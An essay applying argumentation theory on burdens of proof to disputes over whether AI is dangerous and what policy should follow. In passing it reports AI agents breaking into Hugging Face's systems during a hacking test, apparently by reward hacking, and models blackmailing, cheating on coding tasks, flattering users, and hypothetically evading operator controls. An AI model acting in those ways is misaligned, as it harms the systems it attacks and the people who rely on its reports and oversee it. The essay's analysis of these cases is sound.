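# Epistemic and practical burdens of proof in disputes over whether AI is dangerous

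## Two questions: whether AI is dangerous and what to do about it

A burden of proof is an obligation to support a claim or proposal up to a stated standard. The idea is most exact in courts, where a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt or the defendant goes free. Elsewhere people use the phrase more loosely, often to mean little more than that the other side should make its case first. The phrase comes up constantly in disputes over artificial intelligence, where each side says the burden falls on the other. Some researchers and company executives warn that AI systems could do enormous harm, up to killing everyone, while others think the warnings are speculative or wrong.

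Two published demands about who carries the burden of proof seem to contradict each other. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) answered common objections to worrying about AI by arguing that developers, like the makers of any other product, carry the burden of showing that their AI will be safe, whatever its capability and however long people use it. In 2023, many AI researchers and executives signed a statement on the website of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that named AI as an extinction risk. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini, in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, looked at the eight broad risk categories on the same website and found it unclear how any of them except weaponisation could end the species. "The burden of spelling it out", he wrote, "is on those who claim it".

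Cristianini's demand for proof from the people who warn about AI and Yampolskiy's demand for proof from the people who build it may answer different questions. Cristianini's concerns the epistemic question of whether a stated claim about AI danger is true, or how probable it is. Yampolskiy's makes most sense as an answer to the practical question of what a particular person, company or government should do now, given what people know and don't know. A reader could accept both, disbelieving the extinction story until someone spells it out and still wanting a developer to show that a product is safe before selling it.

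### What goes into a burden of proof

Argumentation theorists commonly write a burden of proof as a triple, ⟨party, claim, standard⟩. In a criminal trial, the triple is ⟨the prosecutor, the defendant did it, beyond reasonable doubt⟩. The standard of proof is how strong the support must be to meet the burden. The outcome also depends heavily on the default, which is not part of the triple. The default is what people believe or do if nobody meets the burden. In a trial it is acquittal, and a jury can acquit a defendant while thinking that he probably did it, so what the court does can differ from what the jurors believe.

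A 2024 proposal, *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, gives a nearly complete account of who bears the burden of proof, what they must prove and to what standard. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer must show that its AI system is safe, with evidence good enough to justify high confidence. The proposal cites aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices as precedents. *Affirmative safety* (2024) also appeals to high-risk industries, where the manufacturer has to make the case for safety.

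Yampolskiy's demand puts the burden on the same party for roughly the same claim, but its standard is far stricter, since the proof must cover every domain of use and whatever the system later learns. He concedes that this is "a very high standard to meet". The effect of failing to meet it depends on the default, meaning what happens to a system that hasn't been proven safe. If such a system stays off the market and nobody can meet the standard, the rule is a ban. If it may be sold anyway, the developer may face only some embarrassment. Yampolskiy doesn't specify the default in that passage, and many other arguments about who bears the burden omit it too.

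In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) sets an unusually explicit epistemic burden of proof. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and many (though not all) arguments that AI could escape human control rely on it. Thorstad points out how much growth this requires. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad holds that the hypothesis's advocates must give "many excellent reasons" to think growth of this kind will really happen and keep going. Showing that it is physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest it, is not enough. Until they meet this burden, his default is to place low credence in the hypothesis.

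Thorstad uses credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, to give a fairly precise sense to the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. For him, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, which is its probability before considering the evidence under discussion, and it needs strong evidence to become credible. Suppose a person starts with a credence of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. She then learns something that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise to 20 to 99, a credence of about 17%, so she still thinks the claim is probably false. To reach even odds, she would have needed evidence 99 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.

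Thorstad's default of low credence is itself a position, since someone with a credence of 1% in a claim has a credence of 99% in its denial. The default rests on his reasons for thinking the growth claims implausible, and a person who rejects those reasons will start with a different credence. It also applies only before the evidence is considered. Thorstad published in 2024, and anything learned since then about AI systems that help to build AI systems counts towards meeting the burden or against it.

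Practical burdens also vary with how much the speaker asks for. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, distinguish recommending an action from merely proposing it. Someone who recommends an action has to show that we ought to do it, while someone who proposes it only has to show that we may or can. A legislator who asks colleagues to consider licensing large AI projects therefore has to give them some reason to think that licensing is permissible and feasible. If she says that they must adopt it, she has to show that they ought to. Making either request does not by itself oblige her to prove that AI will otherwise kill people, but if she bases her recommendation on that claim, she has to support it.

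### Belief can wait and action can't

A person can respond to a claim in at least three ways: by believing it, disbelieving it, or suspending judgement about whether it is true. When evidence is thin, suspending judgement is a respectable response, and a researcher can maintain it for an entire career.

People who suspend judgment about whether AI is dangerous still have to decide what to do, and waiting is one of the options. Suppose a company has finished training a model and its tests came back ambiguous. The company can release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back while it runs more tests. Each option has consequences for its customers, its competitors and anyone the model might hurt or help. A government considering a draft law can pass it, reject it or put off the vote, and during the delay companies go on releasing models under the old rules. "We don't know enough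 yet" accurately describes the officials' state of mind, but it doesn't determine which option they should take.

The effect of doing nothing also depends on who does it. If a developer does nothing, its model stays unreleased, but if a regulator does nothing, the developer may release it. Advice to wait for more evidence about the same model therefore favours caution when given to the developer and release when given to the regulator. An argument from ignorance alone is not enough to decide between caution and release.

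Practical defaults need not favour caution. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show a regulator that a new drug is safe before selling it. Most other products can be sold without prior approval, and authorities intervene if problems appear. Both arrangements are ways of acting under uncertainty. Requiring approval delays some useful products or keeps them off the market, while not requiring it lets some dangerous products reach people.

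### Three claims behind "AI is dangerous"

Answering the epistemic question requires a specific claim, and "AI is dangerous" can mean several things. It can mean that AI systems have already caused harm, that a particular system has a dangerous capability (whether or not anyone has used it), or that future AI could cause human extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides blur such distinctions. Critics of the extinction debate move between lethal weapons, harm to individuals and "existential threats" without noting the change. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known writers on the danger, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

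By late 2026, the claim that AI systems have caused harm is about as well supported as claims of this sort get. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI, which was running the agents, concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that they had likely carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Sceptics of extinction risk from AI mostly don't dispute claims of present harm. Yampolskiy calls denial of risk from existing systems "pure denialism", but thinks doubt about future superintelligent systems can reasonably be called scepticism, since the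 evidence there is weaker and nobody can yet test the systems.

The capability claim has to name a system and a capability, and the strength of the evidence depends on both. For computer intrusion, the July attack proves that those agents could do it in that setup. The evidence for weapons is less direct. Swoboda and colleagues cite work by Urbina and colleagues (2022), who showed that an AI system built for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. This capability is real, but it is limited to design, and an attacker would still have to make and deliver the chemical.

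The extinction claim is much harder to assess, and informed people disagree widely about it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the current approach to AI, has put the chance at 10–20% within three decades. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* put that question to five experts, and three said no. Five people are too few to show how common each view is, but enough to show that no consensus exists. In Scientific American in 2025, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, described several ways an AI might wipe out humanity, including flooding the atmosphere with potent greenhouse gases. He judged that each would be immensely hard to carry out, that none could happen by accident, and that the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective.

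The best-known advocates of the extinction claim would presumably reject that last requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training leaves an AI with preferences that its makers neither chose nor can predict, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. As evidence, they cite current models that resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, cheated on coding tasks and fed users' delusions with flattery. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, so it supports a theory of human-like drives at least as well as a theory of alien ones. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a demonstration with an actual hostile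 superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train models over and over until they sound friendly, so friendly talk is poor evidence about what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. One can always tell such a story, they argue, but it is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison seems too easy in one respect, since people have long experience of coworkers and very little of advanced AI, but it shows where the two sides disagree. One side thinks good behaviour so far should count for a lot, and the other thinks training would have produced it whatever was going on inside.

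The agent incidents of 2026 came after this exchange and don't resolve it. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. That looks more like reward hacking (getting the score without doing the task as intended) than a plot against humanity, and Barnett and colleagues had already listed reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The incidents therefore greatly strengthen the claims about harm and capability. How much they strengthen the extinction claim depends on whether one thinks a much more capable system with the same tendency could still be contained, which is roughly what the two sides were already arguing about.

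### Can the two defaults differ?

Barnett and colleagues conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas are "a poor basis for understanding reality or guiding public policy", which answers both questions at once. The same weakness may make the ideas a poor basis for both, but that needs an argument, because evidence too weak to justify believing a claim might still justify a precaution with few downsides.

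The computer scientist and author Cal Newport answers the two questions separately. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he denies that OpenAI or its rival Anthropic can build superintelligent AI and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He also calls the experiments behind the July attack negligent and wants outside intervention in how these companies work. The essay gives little argument for his denial, so readers may doubt it, but his case for intervention doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible. It rests on the nearer harms he expects if the companies carry on as they are, with the July attack as his example, and on his view that their commitment to superintelligence seems to leave them incapable of reform.

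Conversely, people can accept that AI is dangerous and still reject a precaution. Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections includes the view that research on controlling superintelligent AI is a waste of effort because control may be impossible. Someone might likewise think a model is quite dangerous but oppose a licensing law, arguing that it would push the work to less careful developers or give a few large firms a protected market. These claims about the law's effects also need support.

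The thesis to test is that the two questions can have different defaults without inconsistency. A person may keep a low credence in a claim of danger until its advocates support it, and also hold that a company must show certain systems to be safe before releasing them. If the company fails to show this, she concludes that it should not release the system, but she doesn't have to conclude that the system is dangerous. Someone else may, just as consistently, think that danger is likely and hold that a government must justify a restriction before imposing it. The two questions are still related, because the probability of a harm affects what should be done about it.

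The main challenge to separating the two questions comes from pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether a person knows something, or is justified in believing it, depends partly on what is at stake for that person. An engineer with decent test results might know that a model is safe for suggesting recipes but, with equally good results, not know that it is safe to connect to a power grid. If this view is right, an argument about how harmful a mistake would be can change what the engineer is justified in believing, as well as what the engineer should do.

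## How the purpose of a discussion sets its burden of proof

Two scientists who compare test results to find out whether an AI model can help design a weapon are trying to learn something. Ministers looking at the same results may have to decide by Friday whether the company can release the model. Argumentation theorists use differences like this to explain who has to prove what. In the best-known account, by the philosopher Douglas Walton, what participants owe each other depends on what their discussion is for. (These burdens are dialectical, meaning obligations to present evidence to other people, as opposed to the attitudinal burden of having enough evidence for one's own beliefs.)

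*Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* (Walton, 2010) lists seven types of dialogue, each with its own starting situation, a goal the participants share and goals they pursue individually. Persuasion, inquiry and deliberation matter most for arguments about AI. The other four are discovery, negotiation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue, which is roughly a quarrel.

A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinions. Each participant tries to win the other over, and together they aim to resolve the disagreement or at least clarify it. An inquiry starts from a need for proof, and the participants work together to prove or disprove a hypothesis. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton adds that they can also conclude that the evidence is insufficient either way. He thinks an inquiry needs a very high standard of proof because investigators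 want to avoid having to retract a conclusion. Deliberation starts from a practical choice, and the participants share the goal of deciding on the best available course of action, so they all win if they succeed.

People can try to persuade each other about actions as well as facts, so a discussion's topic alone doesn't determine its type. Walton suggests that a public debate on whether colleges should ban fraternities is better seen as persuasion than deliberation, because the debaters have no power to ban anything. By the same reasoning, two commentators publicly debating whether the world should pause AI development are in a persuasion dialogue, while a company's board discussing its own next training run is deliberating. Unlike the commentators, the board can't leave its question open, because the run will either go ahead or not even if the members disagree.

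### What each side has to prove, and how strongly

A persuasion dialogue can be a dispute or a dissent. In a dispute, both sides have a thesis to prove. In Walton's example, a theist must prove that God exists and an atheist must prove that God doesn't. In a dissent, only one side has a thesis, and the other side wins by casting enough doubt on the attempts to prove it, as an agnostic might against the theist. Someone who answers "AI will probably cause human extinction" with "it won't" has entered a dispute and must argue that it won't, while someone who answers "you haven't shown that" has entered a dissent and only needs to cast doubt on the argument for extinction. Refuting an argument that AI is dangerous doesn't establish that AI is safe, so a successful dissenter has shown much less than someone who wins the dispute.

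Walton also separates global burdens from local ones. A global burden determines what a party must prove to win the whole discussion, and to what standard. The participants set it at the start, and it does not shift. A local burden attaches to a particular move, such as making a claim or citing an expert, and can pass back and forth between the parties.

Walton and Macagno, in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), illustrate this with a case from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes the investment. M will invest only if he learns that the investment is profitable. Walton and Macagno imagine A citing a town planner who expects property values in the area to rise. B objects that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A replies that many other experts agree with him. The local burden has moved from A to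 B and back, but A has had the global burden of showing that the investment is profitable throughout the exchange. If M stays in doubt, he keeps his money, so B can win without saying anything. Wigmore pointed out that silence is still risky for B, because B can't tell how little it might take to convince M.

How strong an argument must be to meet the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. Walton gives four standards from Carneades, a formal model of argument designed for computers. Each standard builds on the one before.

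- Scintilla of evidence: at least one argument supports the claim.
- Preponderance of the evidence: the arguments for the claim also weigh more than the arguments against it.
- Clear and convincing evidence: the arguments for the claim outweigh those against it by more than a specified margin.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: in addition, the weight of the arguments against the claim is below a specified limit.

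Suppose the claim is that a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, and that the margin is 0.3 and the limit is 0.1 (all numbers here are invented). A successful test gives the claim a weight of 0.6, and the objection that the test network had no real defences weighs 0.4 against it. The claim meets the preponderance standard, but its lead of 0.2 is smaller than the margin, so the evidence isn't clear and convincing. More successful tests on the same network might raise the support to 0.8, which would be enough for that standard. The claim would still fail the fourth standard, because the objection's weight of 0.4 would remain above the limit. Meeting the fourth standard requires answering the objection, for instance by testing the model on a properly defended network.

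These standards apply to a claim taken by itself. For deliberation, Walton prefers a comparative standard called "best choice", which an option meets if no alternative currently has better arguments. An option with fairly weak support can therefore meet it when every alternative has weaker support. The standard also doesn't favor existing arrangements. Walton discusses a debate in Rhode Island over whether to replace the existing car insurance system with a no-fault one. He grants that a marginal improvement might not justify the change, but his reason is the cost of changing, which is an ordinary argument about consequences and can be weighed against the others.

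### Eight stages of a decision about AI training

Walton takes his account of deliberation from a formal model that McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons published in 2007 in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*. The model has eight stages: open, inform, propose, consider, revise, recommend, confirm and close. A government might go through these stages when considering a limit on the computing power that a company may use to train a single AI model.

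At the open stage, someone raises the governing question, such as "What, if anything, should we do about very large training runs?" Nobody is defending an answer yet, but the wording of the question matters. Asking "Should we limit training?" makes the limit the thing to prove and continuing as before the default if the proof fails.

At the inform stage, the officials share facts, goals, constraints and ways of judging proposals. They might find out how many companies train at this scale, how recent models behaved in safety tests and what existing law lets the government do. They might also agree that they want to prevent catastrophic misuse while keeping medical research going. Under this dialogue model, participants must be open about their interests and information, whereas someone in a persuasion dialogue presents only what helps her case. A company whose next AI model would exceed the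 limit will be tempted to treat the whole proceeding as persuasion.

At the propose stage, the officials list options, such as a hard limit, a licence for runs above a certain size, compulsory testing before release, or no new rule. At the consider stage, anyone may comment on any option. Even an official who favours the hard limit can point out that it would miss small models with dangerous abilities. At the revise stage, the group changes its proposals, and perhaps its goals, in response. The hard limit might become a two-year limit with an exemption for medical models.

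At the recommend stage, an official moves that the government adopt one of the options. The others accept or reject it at the confirm stage, and the deliberation closes once they confirm an option. The original model calls for unanimous acceptance, though it allows other procedures. Godden and Wells point out that under that rule the group adopts the first option to win unanimous support, even if everyone would have preferred another that nobody had moved yet. Walton notes that in actual deliberations new information keeps arriving after the inform stage, and people revise their plans as they see the effects of what they have already done.

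### When a factual question helps the decision

Factual disagreements come up throughout a process like this. When the participants turn from deciding what to do to settling one of these disagreements, they make what Walton calls a dialectical shift, a move from one type of dialogue to another. If the second dialogue helps the first reach its goal, it is embedded in the first. In one of Walton's examples, legislators consult engineers and ecologists while deciding whether to build a dam. Walton and Macagno describe two cyclists at a fork who stop to argue over whether there is construction on the left-hand path. The cyclists are temporarily in a persuasion dialogue about a fact, but they need the answer to choose a path.

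The officials considering a training limit could embed several such dialogues. In an information-seeking dialogue, they could ask engineers whether inspectors could detect a run above the limit. They could commission an inquiry, due before the vote, into whether the newest models give useful help to people making biological weapons. Two officials could argue about whether companies would move their training abroad. In the 2007 model, one participant can ask another to justify a claim during the inform and consider stages. The other must then withdraw the claim or defend it in an embedded persuasion dialogue.

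Some shifts obstruct the original discussion. Walton's standard case is a wage negotiation that deteriorates into a quarrel and ends in a strike. The officials could similarly lose a week to accusations that one of them is trying to get a job at an AI company. A shift to inquiry can also obstruct the decision, even though it looks respectable. Suppose the officials agree not to vote until scientists have proved or disproved that AI could cause human extinction. An inquiry with that aim and the high standard Walton describes might never finish. Meanwhile, the existing rules would stay in force, whether they permit training or ban it, even though no one had recommended them.

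The extinction inquiry could still be useful if it ran alongside the decision and reported its findings so far by a set date. The officials would need to ask whether anything it might plausibly find by then would change their ranking of the options. Walton says deliberators must always weigh a timely decision against better information. A later paper, *Towards a richer model of deliberation dialogue*, extends the eight-stage model to cover new information about changing circumstances and suggests criteria for when to stop discussing. It also allows that a deliberation can succeed without producing a decision.

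### Walton's treatment of dangerous proposals

In *Burdens of Proof in Different Types of Dialogue*, Walton (2014) argues that no global burden of proof exists when a deliberation opens, because nobody has made a proposal yet. Burdens appear later, when participants start to defend particular proposals, and he thinks the deliberation has then shifted to an embedded persuasion dialogue. He keeps the absence of a global burden as a working hypothesis even for what he calls public danger cases, in which a decision could do serious and perhaps irreversible harm to the public, so he holds that neither side should start with the heavier burden in those cases either.

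The precautionary principle seems to require the opposite. In Walton's rough version, if an action might cause severe or irreversible harm and there is no conclusive evidence that it won't, the burden of proof falls on those who want to take the action. The principle was applied early on to ships that discharged bilge, the dirty water that collects in the hull, into the ocean. It let officials prohibit the practice even though too little was known about the effects for a scientific risk assessment. The version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 is weaker. It says governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

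Critics complain that the stronger version of the precautionary principle could block any new food, since nobody can prove with certainty that a new product is safe. They also argue that caution has done harm, citing a cholera outbreak that resulted from fear of chlorinated water and a reluctance to fortify food with folic acid, which reduces birth defects, for fear of masking vitamin B12 deficiency. Walton further objects that the principle doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Proof beyond reasonable doubt seems too demanding for a principle designed for scientific uncertainty.

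His alternative works in two steps. An opponent who says that a proposal would cause serious, irreversible harm must first offer at least a scintilla of evidence. The proposer must then give evidence of safety, and how much depends on how serious and likely the harm is and what benefits the proposal might bring. Suppose a company proposes to train a much more capable model. A critic would need to do more than say that it could be catastrophic, but evidence that the previous model tried to evade its operators' controls would be enough to require a response from the company. The company would have to show more if the feared outcome were mass death than if it were credit card fraud, and less if the model were likely to save many lives.

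Walton doesn't say how to combine these factors, and likelihood is awkward to include because the company and its critic disagree about how likely the harm is. Someone has to make a provisional estimate before anyone knows how much evidence of safety to ask for. The rule also applies to people who propose restrictions. If an official proposes a training limit and a hospital produces some evidence that the limit would delay a life-saving treatment, the official has to answer that evidence to a standard set in the same way.

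Walton also discusses an American dispute over imported drug ingredients. Patients had died after contaminated heparin, a widely used drug that prevents blood clots, was imported into the United States. A member of a congressional committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that an imported ingredient was unsafe. He thought the importing company should have to prove that it was safe. Walton considers two readings of the dispute. The first is that dangerous imports call for a special kind of deliberation that starts with a high burden of proof. The second, which fits his theory better, is that the politicians were deliberating about where to put the burden, and had to argue for their proposed rule as they would for any other proposal.

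### Proposing and recommending

Godden and Wells accept that people often begin a deliberation without a position to defend. But they reject Walton's frequent suggestion that a proposal carries no burdens until someone recommends it. Their main evidence is how people treat each other's suggestions in ordinary conversation.

Godden and Wells imagine a group of academics in East Lansing, Michigan, choosing a restaurant. One suggests the Hard Rock Cafe, and the others take it as a joke because the nearest one is in Chicago. Another, David, suggests the Faculty Club, but a colleague objects that only members can eat there and that the group includes students. By luck, someone else in the group is a member and knows that he can sign the students in as guests, which answers the objection. Godden and Wells still think David was wrong to propose the club as he did, since he had no answer to an objection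 he should have expected. He could have avoided the fault by saying that they might go there if one of them were a member.

They use cases like these to derive four kinds of possibility that a proposer must be ready to show. The action must be physically and technologically possible (worldly possibility), permissible (deontic possibility), and a way of reaching the group's goal or solving its problem (instrumental possibility). The group must also have the time and resources to carry it out (practical possibility). The people deliberating decide what counts as showing these things. A recommender must also be able to show all four, and must explain why the action is better than the alternatives, which a proposer need not do.

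In some later work, Walton and his co-authors argued that a proposal nobody can defend should remain under consideration, because new information might make it defensible. In the later chapter, Walton says that a proposer's only burden is to respond constructively, for example by explaining the plan. Godden and Wells would have the proposer withdraw an indefensible proposal and reintroduce it if such information appears.

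They also disagree about where burdens come from. Godden and Wells argue that people acquire them by taking a position that others don't accept, and that this works the same way in every type of dialogue. If someone challenges a proposal during a deliberation, the proposer has to answer, so Godden and Wells regard it as "merely semantic" whether we say the deliberation has turned into a persuasion dialogue. They seem right. If so, the burdens on "AI is dangerous" and "we should limit training" differ because the two statements claim different things, whatever we call the discussions.

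Walton's types still help explain which reasons are relevant. Godden and Wells themselves note that an argument from bad practical consequences can be legitimate in deliberation but not in inquiry. If a training limit would bankrupt a company, that is a reason against the limit, but not evidence about whether the company's models are dangerous. Similarly, the horror of human extinction can be a reason for precautions without being evidence that extinction is likely.

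### "We could pause", "we should pause" and "we should continue"

Suppose one of the officials says, "We could pause all training runs above a certain size for two years." On Godden and Wells's account, she has to be able to show that this is possible in their four senses. Companies are physically able to stop a training run. She would have to show that the government has the legal power to make them stop, or could get it, and that it would have enough inspectors and some way of detecting large runs. Whether a pause is a way of reaching the officials' goal depends on the goal. A pause could give them time to develop better safety tests, but it would do very little to stop criminals from misusing models that are already public.

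She doesn't have to show that a pause would be better than licensing. If she doesn't know whether inspectors could detect the runs, she can say, "If we could detect large runs, we could pause them." She has then disclosed the weak point, and her colleagues can try to fix it.

Saying "we should pause" commits her to much more. Her recommendation now fails if licensing would work better. What she has to prove about AI depends on her reasons for a pause. If she argues that even a small chance of losing control justifies a two-year delay, she has to show only that the small chance exists, which is easier than showing that the next models will probably escape control. But she also needs evidence that the delay wouldn't do too much harm.

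People sometimes say that the world ought to pause AI development but can't, because governments will never cooperate. Godden and Wells regard statements of the form "we ought to, but we can't" as incoherent. These speakers probably mean that a pause would be good if governments could agree to one. That view is coherent, but it isn't yet a recommendation to any particular government.

"We should continue" is also a recommendation, and it has the same kind of burden. The speaker has to show that continuing is permissible and achieves what the group wants, and that it is better than pausing, licensing or anything else on the list. Saying that nobody has proved AI dangerous doesn't meet this burden.

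An official who says only "you haven't shown that we should pause" is, by contrast, a dissenter, so he can raise doubts without defending a policy of his own. If the motion fails, companies will carry on, and he may get that result without anyone having argued for it, much as B does when M keeps his money. Godden and Wells's burdens don't prevent this, because they fall on people who propose options, and nobody has to propose carrying on. The best-choice standard helps if the officials list continuing among the options and ask someone to make the case for it. If a pause were already in force, someone who merely doubted the case for ending it would have the same advantage.

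### How different is a local burden?

Walton refuses to place a heavier burden on one side at the start of a discussion, but he accepts unequal burdens once an opponent has given some evidence of serious harm. For many proposals about AI, this would differ little in practice from the precautionary principle, which requires the company to show safety from the start. The opponent needs only a scintilla of evidence, meaning a single supporting argument, and anyone who opposes training more capable agents can now cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company that wants to train them must then show safety.

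Godden and Wells question the distinction between global and local burdens more generally. In ordinary arguments, people discover their disagreements as they go, rather than first agreeing on who must prove what. Each new disagreement starts a smaller discussion with its own burden, so what Walton calls a local burden is, on this view, a global burden for that smaller discussion. If the company and its critic start arguing about whether the model is safe, the company's burden is local to the government's decision but global to the argument about safety.

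The choice between the two kinds of burden matters most when evidence is scarce because nobody has looked for it. A company usually knows far more about an unreleased model than its critics do. If the critics must produce evidence first, the company may never have to answer, even if a few days of testing would have revealed a danger. If the burden is in place from the start, the company has to run the tests. The bilge case raises the same problem for Walton. Officials knew too little about the effects of the discharges to assess the risk, and on a strict reading of his rule the ships could have kept discharging until someone found evidence of harm. He mentions unequal access to evidence as a factor in allocating local burdens, but his two-step rule leaves it out.

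An opening burden has to be limited to dangerous cases, since hardly anyone wants the developer of a program that recommends films to prove that it won't cause a catastrophe. But deciding which cases are dangerous also takes evidence, so part of the argument that Walton would place in the deliberation happens before it starts.

Walton sets a threshold for evidence of safety and also says that the best-supported option should win, although he allows a different standard where the discussion calls for one. He doesn't say which should prevail when they conflict. A company that can't show safety loses under a fixed burden. Under the best-choice standard, its failure counts heavily against the proposal, but the proposal could still win if every alternative had weaker arguments.

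Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate making a rule from applying it. Legislators deciding whether drug importers must prove safety can start with no burden on either side and compare that rule with the alternatives. A port inspector can't repeat their deliberation for every crate. Once the rule is law, she is more like the man in another of Wigmore's examples, who finds a purse on a crowded pavement and keeps it until a claimant can describe exactly what is inside. Walton classifies that exchange as persuasion about who owns the purse, with the burden on the claimant. A licensing hearing for an AI model could work the same way, with the burden of showing safety assigned to the developer before the hearing began. This would be consistent with Walton's view of deliberation as long as the legislators had argued for that rule against the alternatives, including leaving the burden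 with the regulator.

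## Why inquiry has even standards and action need not

The rule about the purse determines who keeps it. Someone who only wonders whose purse it is has no reason to side with the finder, and can hold "it's hers" and "it isn't hers" to the same standard of evidence. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) argues that the same holds for inquiry in general. When people only want to know whether a claim is true, neither side needs better evidence than the other. The standards can differ only when people have a further purpose, such as deciding what to do.

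Aijaz and colleagues start with the philosopher William Lycan's claim that a person who calls something impossible owes an argument, unless it is obviously impossible, while a person who calls it possible owes none. This seems odd if people should proportion their beliefs to the evidence, because both people would then need evidence. Yet nobody asks for evidence when a friend remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, and a person who denied it would have to explain himself. Aijaz and colleagues think it is reasonable both to require evidence for either belief and to expect only the person who denies the extinction to defend his view, because people use "burden of proof" for two different obligations, one attitudinal and one dialectical.

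### Having evidence and giving it

People who take a stance on a claim acquire an attitudinal burden, the requirement to have enough evidence for their own position. Taking a stance can mean believing the claim, treating it as worth investigating, or acting in a way that would have bad consequences if it were false. Rejecting a claim means accepting its negation, so people who reject it have an attitudinal burden too. The burden is heavier when the standard of proof is stricter, and the standard depends partly on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a model can write malware needs more evidence than a colleague deciding whether the question deserves a week of testing.

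A dialectical burden is a requirement to give evidence to others. Its weight is the amount of work involved, which depends on how strict the standard is, how pressing the obligation is and how easily a well-informed person could meet it. Aijaz and colleagues use visa rules to explain how this burden differs from the requirement to have evidence. A foreigner who needs a visa to be in the United States must have it the whole time but only sometimes has to show it.

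Only a dialectical burden can pass from one person to another. In one example, a drill sergeant insists that a recruit isn't in pain. The recruit reminds the sergeant that a girder fell on him, and it is then the sergeant's turn to argue. An attitudinal burden doesn't pass to anyone else, because a person who has enough evidence for a belief still needs to have that evidence.

### The same standard for a claim and its denial

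Suppose two researchers are curious whether a model can design a working computer virus, and nothing practical depends on the answer. After a test, their credence that it can rises from 30% to 45%, so their credence that it can't falls from 70% to 55%. Aijaz and colleagues conclude from this that establishing a claim can't require a stricter standard than establishing its denial.

The fact that the two credences add up to 100% doesn't show that the two thresholds must be equal. The researchers could require a credence of 90% before believing that the model can design a virus, but believe that it can't as soon as that credence fell below 50%. At 40%, they would believe that it can't while thinking there was a 40% chance that it could. To rule this out, we have to add that neither mistake is worse than the other in a pure inquiry, so the researchers have no reason to accept weaker evidence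 for "it can't" than for "it can". Aijaz and colleagues say that the advantages and disadvantages of acting don't arise in such an inquiry, and this seems to be the most important part of their argument. If the researchers require 90% before believing either answer, they will suspend judgement whenever their credence that the model can do it is between 10% and 90%.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argued that legitimate uneven burdens are much rarer than textbooks suggest. They think that in an inquiry aimed at truth the burden is generally "on all of us alike", and they use the history of ulcer research to show what can go wrong when it is uneven. In the early 1980s, doctors accepted that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that a bacterium was the cause, including a study in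 which every participant with a duodenal ulcer carried it. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of 67 submissions for its annual meeting that year, including this study. A controlled trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, according to Dare and Kingsbury, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think researchers had treated the acid theory as a default and placed too heavy a burden on its rival.

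A critic of this history points out that the existing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and were remarkably safe, whereas the proposed antibiotics had definite side effects. Dare and Kingsbury accept that this may have justified asking for more evidence. But it could justify asking for more only when deciding what to prescribe, because an antibiotic's side effects are not evidence about what causes ulcers. A doctor could have thought that bacteria probably caused ulcers and still kept prescribing the safer drugs.

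Many scientists think the proponent of a new theory has a heavier burden than the defender of an accepted one. Dare and Kingsbury reply that both have to meet the same standard, and that the defender finds it easier because other people have done most of the work of meeting it. In disputes about future AI, neither side has much to cite. Someone who says current methods will produce uncontrollable superintelligent systems can't point to decades of experiments with such systems, and neither can someone who says those systems will be easy to control.

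### A ladder and a fork in the road

Aijaz and colleagues adapt their main example of an uneven standard from Dare and Kingsbury. A man comes to clean a relative's gutters and finds that his ladder is too short, but the relative has a longer one. Without good evidence that the longer ladder is safe, he should stay on the ground, even if he has no evidence that it is unsafe.

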